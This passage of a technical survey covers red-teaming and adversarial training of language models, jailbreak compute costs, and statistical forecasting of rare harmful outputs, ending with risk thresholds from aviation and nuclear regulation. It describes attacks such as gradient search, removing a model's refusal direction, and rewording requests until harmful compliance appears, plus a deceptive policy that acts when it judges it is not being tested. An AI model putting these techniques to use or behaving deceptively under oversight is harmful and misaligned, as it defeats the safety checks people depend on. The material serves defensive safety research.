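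When attacker and defender learn together, an attacker that always loses also stops learning, as in Christiano's game. Many of these systems use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the attacker makes a group of attempts at the same goal. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the training signal for that attempt is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

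If the defender blocks every attempt, all the rewards are equal and the training signal is set to zero. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, saw this happen when neither side had been trained for its role beforehand, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. So they first trained the attacker alone. Without this step, the final defenders were less safe on average, though results varied widely between runs.

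The same team at Microsoft tested whether a larger attacker helps. They trained a defender with 7 billion parameters against either an attacker of the same size or one with 14 billion. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded in four public tests. Its last row gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered. AdvGame is another group's training method.

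| | Before training | 7B attacker | 14B attacker | AdvGame, 7B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 | 8.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 | 10.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 | 94.4 |

The larger attacker produced the safer defender in all four tests, but the differences on Do-Anything-Now and WildGuardTest were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same method. The defender trained against the larger attacker refused 11.2% of harmless requests, compared with 4.4% for the one trained against the smaller attacker, so some of the gain may come from refusing more requests overall. With a 7B attacker, AdvGame matched or beat both defenders, which suggests the training method matters at least as much as the attacker's size.

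He and colleagues found a case where training against the more successful attacker seemed to produce the weaker defender. They ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 training tasks and then retrained agents on the attacks that had worked. They retrained each agent by reinforcement learning and, separately, by having it imitate its own behaviour on clean tasks. They then tested the agents on 40 new tasks with three attacks that the agents had not seen in training, including the genetic search. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. The last column is for the team's own attacker.

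| Agent and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

During training, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B, while RL-Hammer broke 33%. On Llama, PISmith broke 27% and RL-Hammer broke 25%. Yet in three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to break than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

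This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks out of 40. The gap is large only in the first row, and even there a simple test that treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06. A much higher attacker success rate in training brought no clear benefit, but the results don't show that it does harm, because PIPETTE's own attacker had the highest success rate in training (71% and 41%) and also produced the most robust agent in every row.

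An agent can also have low numbers in the table because it no longer does much. The Llama agent trained to imitate clean behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40% before training.

He and colleagues suggest that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept rewording a few strategies. Both have incentives for variety, but they measure it by the wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing the phrasing or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE measures variety by strategy instead. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the system builds up a dictionary of common strategies from these descriptions. Another model then rates how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, on a scale $E$ from 0 to 1. As well as a reward for success, the attacker receives

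$$r_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}1-E & \text{if the attack succeeds}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

A reworded version of an old attack has an $E$ close to 1 and earns almost no extra reward. The team regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary, so the attacker can't keep earning the extra reward with the same discovery.

The team checked the explanation by measuring how well each attacker's strategies accounted for attacks it had never seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell from early on, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. But nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement. The three sets of training attacks also differed in size, and the team doesn't claim that variety is the only cause.

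An example shows how an attacker can win more often and teach less. Suppose an agent has four weaknesses, and each is present in half of all tasks, independently of the others. One attacker knows only the first weakness and exploits it perfectly, so it succeeds in 50% of the training tasks. Another knows the first three but picks one at random for each task and exploits it only half the time, so it succeeds in 25%. If training repairs every weakness that an attacker has used, the first attacker leaves three and the second leaves one. A later attacker who tries everything then succeeds in

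$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=87.5\%\quad\text{or}\quad 1-\tfrac12=50\%$$

of tasks. The attacker with half the training successes has produced a much safer agent.

These results are compatible if an attacker's strength has two parts: how hard the failures it can find are, and how many kinds it finds. The random-token attack couldn't produce hard failures, so training against it didn't protect the classifiers from the gradient attack. A 14B attacker probably finds harder failures than a 7B one, which would explain its modest advantage. PISmith found many failures, but perhaps of only a few kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers also settled on a narrow set of approaches, and think this may be why their defenders did poorly on Do-Anything-Now. GPT-Red's varied defenders address the same problem, but Wallace and colleagues support their claim of diversity mainly by inspecting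 attacks and checking how well they transfer.

PIPETTE attacks the agent once and retrains it once, so even a varied attacker would miss weaknesses that appear only after the retraining. A second round may be hard to start, because the retrained agent might block so many attacks that a new attacker gets too few successes to learn from. The new attacker might then do poorly because of how it was trained, not because the agent is safer, as in some of the Go rounds.

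### What the defence costs as models grow

If a strong attacker is available, a further concern is whether developers can afford to train against it as their models grow. Canale measured the compute that Howe's spam classifiers needed to bring the strong attack's success rate down to 10%, including the cost of generating the attacks. For a classifier with $N$ parameters, the requirement grew in proportion to

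$$N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A classifier ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defence compute. The models had all learned from the same amount of text, so the cost of the original training grows tenfold. As a share of that cost, the defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The largest classifier had only 2.6 billion parameters, and filtering spam is far simpler than acting as an agent that reads email and moves money. The smaller classifiers also went through more rounds of training, up to 60 compared with 5 for the largest, which may have inflated their costs and made the exponent look too small. For the four smallest, which all had the same number of rounds, the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be much use.

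The attack in the final test was also equally strong at every model size and of the same kind as the attack in training. The exponent therefore describes the compute needed to keep up with an attacker who doesn't improve. Canale notes that in Howe and colleagues' original study, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did from adversarial training. Defending against a fixed attack can take less compute over time even while attackers who use more compute every year gain a growing advantage.

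### Repeated attempts and the cost of success

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker had. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, an attacker asks two models to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts reports an attack success rate of 100% for both models, although the second took ten times as much effort.

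A low rate per attempt can be just as misleading. Let $s$ be the average success rate of a single attempt over many scenarios, and let $R(k)$ be the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts in each scenario are independent and equally likely to work, then

$$s\;\le\;R(k)\;\le\;1-(1-s)^k .$$

The lower limit applies if some scenarios always fail and the rest never do, because repetition then gains the attacker nothing. The upper limit applies if every scenario is equally vulnerable. With $s=4\%$, the range widens quickly:

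| Attempts per scenario | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | 34% |
| 100 | 4% | 98% |

A model with an average attack success rate of 4% per attempt could therefore resist repeated attempts in 96% of scenarios, or eventually fail in almost all of them. An attacker who learns from each refusal can even exceed the upper limit, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first. GPT-Red's result of less than 4% is an average over attempts, each of which could include practice on the model. This average does not show how the successes were spread across scenarios.

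A risk-compute curve plots the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded against the compute spent. To draw one, Ehghaghi and colleagues run the attack on a set of harmful requests and record the share that have succeeded by each number of queries. They also add up the average compute spent per request, counting every run of the target model, of any model that helps write the attack, and of the model that judges the result. One useful summary of the curve is the compute at which half of the requests have succeeded.

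The table compares two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on HarmBench, with compute in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Attack | Success within 10 queries, 0.5B / 7B | Compute for 50% success, 0.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 99% / 94% | 8.2 / 22.8 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 99% / 97% | 15.5 / 38.9 |
| Gradient search | 99% / 73% | 20.0 / 399.7 |

The first two attacks succeed almost as often against the larger model as against the smaller one, but they need two to three times as much compute to break it. Gradient search needs 20 times as much. An attacker can choose whichever method needs the least compute, so resistance to gradient search offers little protection while the templates still work. A modern data-centre processor can perform 22.8 trillion operations in less than a second.

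Most of the 20-fold increase in compute would appear even if attacks on the larger model took no more steps than attacks on the smaller one. Nearly all the compute in a gradient search goes into running the target model, and a 7B model takes about 14 times as much compute to run as a 0.5B one. The extra compute is an obstacle to attackers who run the model on their own machines, but when someone attacks a commercial chatbot through its website, the company pays for running the model.

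The curves can also show that a defence has strengthened a model against one attack but weakened it against another. Rewriting attacks succeeded within ten queries 75% of the time against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, compared with 98% for the original. But the extra training raised the success rate of gradient search from 36% to 67%. Within a single model, the effort needed for a successful attack also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so an average over categories can hide one that is easy to attack.

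These measurements stop at ten queries, but a patient attacker can make thousands. Measuring an attack by its compute also leaves out the time that people spend on it, which Redwood's contractors measured in minutes, and the risk that a provider notices the attempts and closes the account. Repeating a prompt injection may take no extra effort, since someone who hides an instruction on a popular web page gets another attempt each time a new agent reads it.

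## Forecasting rare failures of language models at deployment scale

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may then send it billions a day. If the model handles 1,000 test queries safely, the $3/n$ rule bounds its failure rate at 0.3% per query, or up to 3,000 failures per million. To do better without running millions of tests, developers need to learn more from each query than whether it failed. They often can, because the model picks its words at random, and a query that got a safe answer may have had a one in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one.

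### Counting near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is $f(x)$ from the driving tests, the probability that the policy fails in situation $x$, where $x$ is now a query. The failure rate per query is the average elicitation probability over the queries that users send.

Testers can measure $f(x)$ by asking the same question many times and counting the bad answers. If the bad answer is one particular sentence, they can calculate its probability with much less computation. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a sentence has ten words and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.2, the product is about $10^{-7}$. Testers can calculate this in a single run, whereas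 they would need tens of millions of answers to see the sentence appear.

An unsuccessful red team then tells developers more than that every attack failed. Suppose 1,000 attacks all fail, but the best had a 1% chance of working. The developers know that the red team came close, and they can ask how much closer it would come with a million attacks of the same kind.

### Extending the tail

To answer that, Jones and colleagues give each query a score,

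$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln f),$$

which rises as $f$ rises and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then look at the share of queries that score above a given level. Near the top of the range, they expect the logarithm of this share to fall in a straight line:

$$\ln(\text{share of queries above }\psi)\approx b-k\psi .$$

They fit $b$ and $k$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the size of the deployment. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives $f_n$, the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries. Rearranged, the formula is

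$$-\ln f_n = C\,n^{-1/k},\qquad C=e^{-b/k}.$$

So each time $n$ grows tenfold, $-\ln f_n$ shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose a test shows that one query in 100 has an $f$ above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has an $f$ above 0.001. Then $-\log_{10} f_n$ falls from 4 to 3 as $n$ goes from 100 to 1,000, and each further tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by 3/4.

| Share of queries | $-\log_{10} f$ | $f$ exceeds |
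|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.27 | 0.05 |

The worst query in a million would therefore have about a 5% chance of getting a bad answer. If the model answered each of the million queries once, the riskiest 10,000 would produce about five bad answers on average, and the chance of at least one would be above 99%. The ten riskiest would produce only about a third of a bad answer on average. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the chance of at least one bad answer could be high even when no single query was likely to cause one.

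The line is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the one-in-1,000 level had come out at 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the worst in a million would be 1.4%, and at 0.002 it would be 15%. Errors of this size are easy to make because the most dangerous of 1,000 sampled queries can be more or less rare than one in 1,000. In nine tests out of ten, its rarity lies between one in 330 and one in 20,000. Fitting ten points instead of one reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

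Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three shapes. The points should lie on a straight line if that shape is the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues justify choosing it by analogy with the scaling laws of language models, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. They treat drawing more queries as a kind of optimisation that should follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but we need data to tell whether it fits.

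### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated how likely four versions of Claude were to give a specified harmful answer to each query. Then they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the actual results on the remaining queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

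The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with $f$ above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety forecast. But 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of these large misses. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time, so when the line was wrong, it usually overestimated the risk.

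The specified answer is a crude stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted how many contained a key term. The forecasts were now off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst one in the test gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3. However, the conditions were much easier, because the deployment had at most 10,000 queries and the failures were common enough to show up in a few hundred answers.

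The team also tried forecasting without an attacker. It wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model used in its product) and asked Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and the bell curve's by 0.12. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the alternative, the ones developers most need to forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the bell curve. A model's choice between two options may also differ from what it would do when working on its own.

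A red team can use these forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues compared two attackers, a cheap model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query, and forecast which would find the more dangerous query for the same money. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

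### Rare answers to a single query

Measuring the chance of any harmful answer, however it is worded, takes a lot of sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a few samples can be. They gave five openly available models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

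To measure these chances with fewer samples, the team uses importance sampling, as in the driving tests, but makes dangerous answers more common instead of dangerous situations. It works as follows:

1. Compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and find the direction in which they differ. This direction largely controls whether the model refuses.
2. Remove part of that direction while the model runs. The result is an unsafe version that complies far more often.
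3. Sample answers from the unsafe version, and have another language model judge which are harmful.
4. Reweight the harmful answers to estimate $f$. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

If the original model gives a failing answer with probability $10^{-6}$ and the unsafe version gives it with probability $10^{-2}$, the answer counts as 0.0001 of a failure. As in long driving episodes, this weight is a product of many ratios and can become extreme. The team limits this by blending the two versions, or by letting the unsafe version write only the opening and the original model write the rest, where every ratio is 1. The team tests these settings on a tenth of the requests and picks the combination that should give the smallest error.

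The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, the team could estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$. At that rate, plain sampling would have a 95% chance of finding nothing in 500 answers.

The method's accuracy for much rarer answers is harder to judge, because the team checked it against 10,000 plain samples per query. A query with $f=10^{-4}$ has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answer in that many samples, and the comparison left out queries that produced none. One published estimate is $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too low to verify by sampling. The judge's errors also limit how low an estimate can usefully go. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a query with a true rate of one in a million would look about 100 times as dangerous as it is. Building the unsafe version also requires access to the model's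 weights.

The team then had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make the request more effective. The rewordings changed $f$ by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19%. Across 100 requests, with 100 samples per wording, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the most dangerous rewordings. A low $f$ for one wording is therefore weak evidence that $f$ is low for other wordings of the same request.

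Angell and colleagues make their own forecast for unseen queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with $f$ at or below a level $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds the level, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 5,000 new queries will too. The team tested the formula by randomly assigning 30% of its 7,725 rewordings to the test and 70% to the deployment, and the forecasts were close. The check was undemanding because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test and, with 25 rewordings of each request, a random split would have put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets.

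The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst test query. If no test query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau)=1$ and the forecast is zero, even for a billion new queries. Jones and colleagues can forecast beyond the test because they assume a shape for the tail, but they mostly had to use a fixed sentence as a stand-in for harmful output. Combining the two methods, which Angell and colleagues suggest but did not try, would address both weaknesses.

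### Estimating failures that no search has found

All these methods need queries or answers that reveal some danger. The Alignment Research Center starts with the case in which the red team finds none. It argues that adversarial training can leave some failures uncorrected, because users and attackers may search further than the red team did and a capable policy may behave safely when it suspects a test. When failures are too rare for any practical search to find, developers need a way to estimate their probability without an example.

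Even a rough estimate of the probability of failure could expose a deceptive policy. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless policy is very unlikely to take one by accident. A deceptive policy takes one when it detects an opportunity, and it will occasionally mistake a test for an opportunity. Suppose it does so once in a trillion tests, while a harmless policy would fail by accident once in $10^{30}$. No red team would notice the difference, but we could still tell the two policies apart using an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million.

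The organisation's simplest method describes the inputs by a bell curve and works out, layer by layer, what distribution of activations they produce. This resembles interval bound propagation, with a probability distribution in place of a range. In the toy car policy used earlier to explain that technique, the acceleration was $y=h_1-h_2$, with

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2).$$

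Suppose the two readings vary independently around $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an acceleration above 1.2 counts as a failure. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ have a mean of 3, and the maximum with zero practically never matters. Their variances are 0.05 and 0.02, and their covariance is 0.01. The variance of $y$ is therefore

$$0.05+0.02-2\times0.01=0.05,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 0.224. The limit of 1.2 lies 5.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about $4\times10^{-8}$. Nobody had to find a failing input, and a million random tests would almost certainly not have contained one.

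The estimate must account for how the parts of the network vary together. Ignoring their covariance would give a variance of 0.07 and an estimate of $2.9\times10^{-6}$, about 70 times too high. An approximation for a large network has to leave out most of these covariances.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which this makes the estimate badly wrong. One layer calculates a yes-or-no function of the input. The next layer calculates the same function again and reports a failure if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the policy always fails. But if the function is too complicated for the estimator to analyze, it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and puts the failure rate at 50%. If the policy failed only when 40 such pairs all agreed, the estimate would be $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, even though the policy would still fail every time.

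The organisation therefore considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly as an illustration. It also acknowledges that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general. It has a narrower hope for policies that deliberately cause harm. Training must have used some information to produce such a policy, so a process that updates its estimate throughout training might use the same information. Nobody has shown how to do this for a realistic network. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes later work by Wu and colleagues in which calculations of this general kind can beat random sampling, including on rare events, but only for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

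### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods that search for failures with methods that extrapolate from the model's internals. The models had only one, two or four layers. Each model read a string of random tokens (words or pieces of words) and output the next token to which it assigned the highest probability. A model "failed" when it output one particular token that it almost never produced.

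The setting is artificial, but it let the researchers find the correct probabilities. For eight kinds of random string, such as Python code or English words, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each method $2^{16}$ runs, about 65,000, to estimate those probabilities.

| Method | What it does | Must it find a failing input? |
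|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | Uses gradients to make helpful tokens more common at each position, then reweights | Yes |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Changes one token at a time, drifting towards inputs that favour the target, then reweights | Yes |
| Recombination | Splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part | No |
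| Bell curve | Measures how far the target falls short of the winning token, and extrapolates | No |

Recombination turns 65,000 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones by splitting each activation into two parts and pairing every first part with every second part. Suppose the target token wins only if both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one run out of 10,000. In 65,000 runs, each part is unusual about six or seven times, but there is almost certainly no run in which both are. Recombination gives an estimate of about $10^{-8}$, which is correct if the parts are independent. If one part being unusual makes the other ten times likelier to be unusual, the true probability is $10^{-7}$ and the estimate is ten times too low.

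Both kinds of importance sampling did better than recombination, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, the independent-token version did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

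Wu and Hilton don't establish why importance sampling did better, but the setting favoured it. A gradient search in a very small model finds many of the failing inputs, and the researchers had defined the input distribution themselves, so they could calculate every weight exactly. The remaining error comes from chance and from failures the search missed. Recombination has an additional error whenever its two parts depend on each other, and taking more samples doesn't remove it.

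The scoring may have helped too. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, the penalty was

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1 .$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits a safety test. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in real use.

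Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite at zero, so they didn't need the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, both kinds of importance sampling often found no failing input and returned zero. Recombination never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also tested their own method, which breaks a rare event into stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight stages, the estimate is $0.1^8=10^{-8}$. When the penalty treated over- and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied with recombination on the third. When the penalty punished underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because its errors were mostly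 overestimates. The new method's worst underestimates arose because the copies followed a fitted distribution whose tails didn't match those of the real activations.

When a red team's search fails, it reports an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous error for a catastrophe because a safe model would give the same result. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become a form of importance sampling if testers can calculate the weights, and that training a model to lower the resulting estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. They remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't share the red team's blind spots. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of about $2^{-256}$.

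### When real queries differ from the test

Each of these estimates applies to a stated distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Wu and Hilton define theirs with a formula. Suppose the most dangerous query in the earlier example, which drew a bad answer 5% of the time, becomes popular, rising from one in a million queries to one in 100. The same model would then produce about 540 bad answers per million queries instead of five.

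Users who adapt can cause such a shift deliberately. Someone who discovers the 5% query can send it repeatedly, with about an even chance of success within 13 attempts. They can also reword it after each refusal, and the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested show how much that can achieve without any skill. The attackers in Jones and colleagues' tests did neither, because a model wrote all their queries in advance.

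A forecast can fail even if users behave as expected, because the tail may have a different shape beyond the tested range. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an unusual combination of topics that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one. In the other 99% of tests, the ten highest scores lie on the same line as before, and the forecast for the worst query in a million is 5% instead of 90%. These queries alone would cause nine failures per million, more than the line predicts for all queries combined. A planted trigger is an extreme case of this problem. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, so they could not check whether the line holds for billions of queries.

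One response is to estimate failures over a distribution much wider than real use, which gives some probability to anything users might send. If no input is more than $a=10^6$ times as likely in use as in the wide distribution, then guaranteeing a failure rate below $10^{-8}$ in use requires showing that the rate in the wide distribution is below $10^{-14}$. Sampling can't show that, so developers would need to calculate the rate from the policy's internals. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a harmless policy doesn't trigger it on strange inputs at a rate above $10^{-14}$.

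A more practical response is to keep forecasting while the model is in use. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers track the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries and refit the line as it rises. This monitoring would pick up gradual changes in what people ask, and developers could use the growing sample to check whether the tail still follows the line. But this monitoring would give little warning of a new jailbreak that spreads to thousands of users within a day of first working.

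## Which failure probabilities count as acceptable

An estimated failure rate can settle whether to use a policy only if someone has decided how high a rate is tolerable. Developers can set that limit by weighing the harm of a failure against the benefit of running the policy, or by adopting a standard that already applies to something else, such as aircraft or human drivers.

### Weighing harm against benefit

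Let $b$ be the benefit of one episode, $L$ the loss from one catastrophic failure in the same units, and $p$ the failure rate per episode. On average, an episode is worth $b-pL$, so the policy is worth running only if

$$p<\frac{b}{L}.$$

Uesato and colleagues imagine a driverless-car company for which $L$ is $10^8$ times the benefit of a mile, so its break-even rate is $10^{-8}$ per mile.

The result depends on whose benefits and losses go into the formula. Suppose a mile is worth 50 cents to a passenger, and a government values preventing one death at $10 million. If we count only deaths, the break-even rate is $5\times10^{-8}$ per mile, or five deaths per 100 million miles, which is about four times the rate on American roads. A car just below the break-even rate would be better than no car, but passengers would be safer with a human driver.

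The formula should therefore compare the policy with the best alternative. If human drivers fail at a rate $p_h$, and the car saves $s$ per mile compared with them, the car is the better choice when

$$p<p_h+\frac{s}{L}.$$

At the same value per death, a saving of 10 cents a mile would justify one extra death per 100 million miles, which would almost double the death rate. Many people would object, especially since some of the dead would be pedestrians who got none of the saving. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that limits of this kind rely mainly on the principle of utility, although regulators can build in other principles. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

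Developers never know $p$ exactly, so the average value of an episode depends on the average of $p$ over all the values they think possible. If every rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, that average after $n$ clean miles is $1/(n+2)$. The company in the example would then break even after about 100 million clean miles, the same distance that Uesato and colleagues give as the minimum.

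Averaging makes unlikely mistakes expensive. Suppose developers are 99% sure that their car fails once in a billion miles, but see a 1% chance that the red team missed something and the true rate is $10^{-5}$. The average is

$$0.99\times10^{-9}+0.01\times10^{-5}\approx10^{-7},$$

or ten times the break-even rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the red team was too weak. More clean tests by the same red team would hardly lower it.

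### Limits for aircraft, machinery, nuclear plants and roads

The table gives three official limits and, for comparison, the road death rate that American society tolerates. Koessler and colleagues quote the aviation and nuclear figures from the regulators.

| Field | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| American civil aircraft | A failure condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing | At most $10^{-9}$ per flight hour |
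| Machinery and industrial plants, IEC 61508, highest safety level | Dangerous failure of a safety function that works continuously | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ per hour |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above $10^{-4}$ per plant-year, broadly acceptable below $10^{-6}$ |
| American roads, 2024 | Death in traffic | About 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles |

European guidance on certifying large aircraft explains where the aviation figure comes from. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

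$$\frac{10^{-6}\times0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, and the allowance for the whole aircraft is about $10^{-7}$ per hour. This matters when people compare it with other risks. At 30 miles per hour, the road death rate is about $3.6\times10^{-7}$ per hour of driving. That is 360 times the figure in the table for aircraft, but less than four times the allowance for all the aircraft's systems together. (One aircraft accident can also kill hundreds of people.)

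IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a separate scale for functions that act only when something else goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. At the highest level, these functions may fail between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the times they are needed. If a plant needs its shutdown once in ten years, and the shutdown fails one time in 10,000, an accident happens once in 100,000 years on average. Engineers can test the shutdown with about 30,000 trials without a failure on a test rig, rather than waiting for a plant to run that long.

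Between the two British nuclear limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose 1,000 neighbours of a plant each face a risk of $10^{-5}$ a year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 40 years. It would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator must fit the valve if it costs £300,000, and probably if it costs £600,000, but not if it costs £50 million. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the rule vague and blame it for harmful risk aversion and for stifling innovation. But it keeps operators looking for improvements after they have met the upper limit, which a single limit would not do.

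### How engineers support a rate that nobody can test

By the $3/n$ rule, showing a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour takes 3 billion failure-free flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to log them. Aircraft manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the design and the failure rates of its parts, which are high enough to measure.

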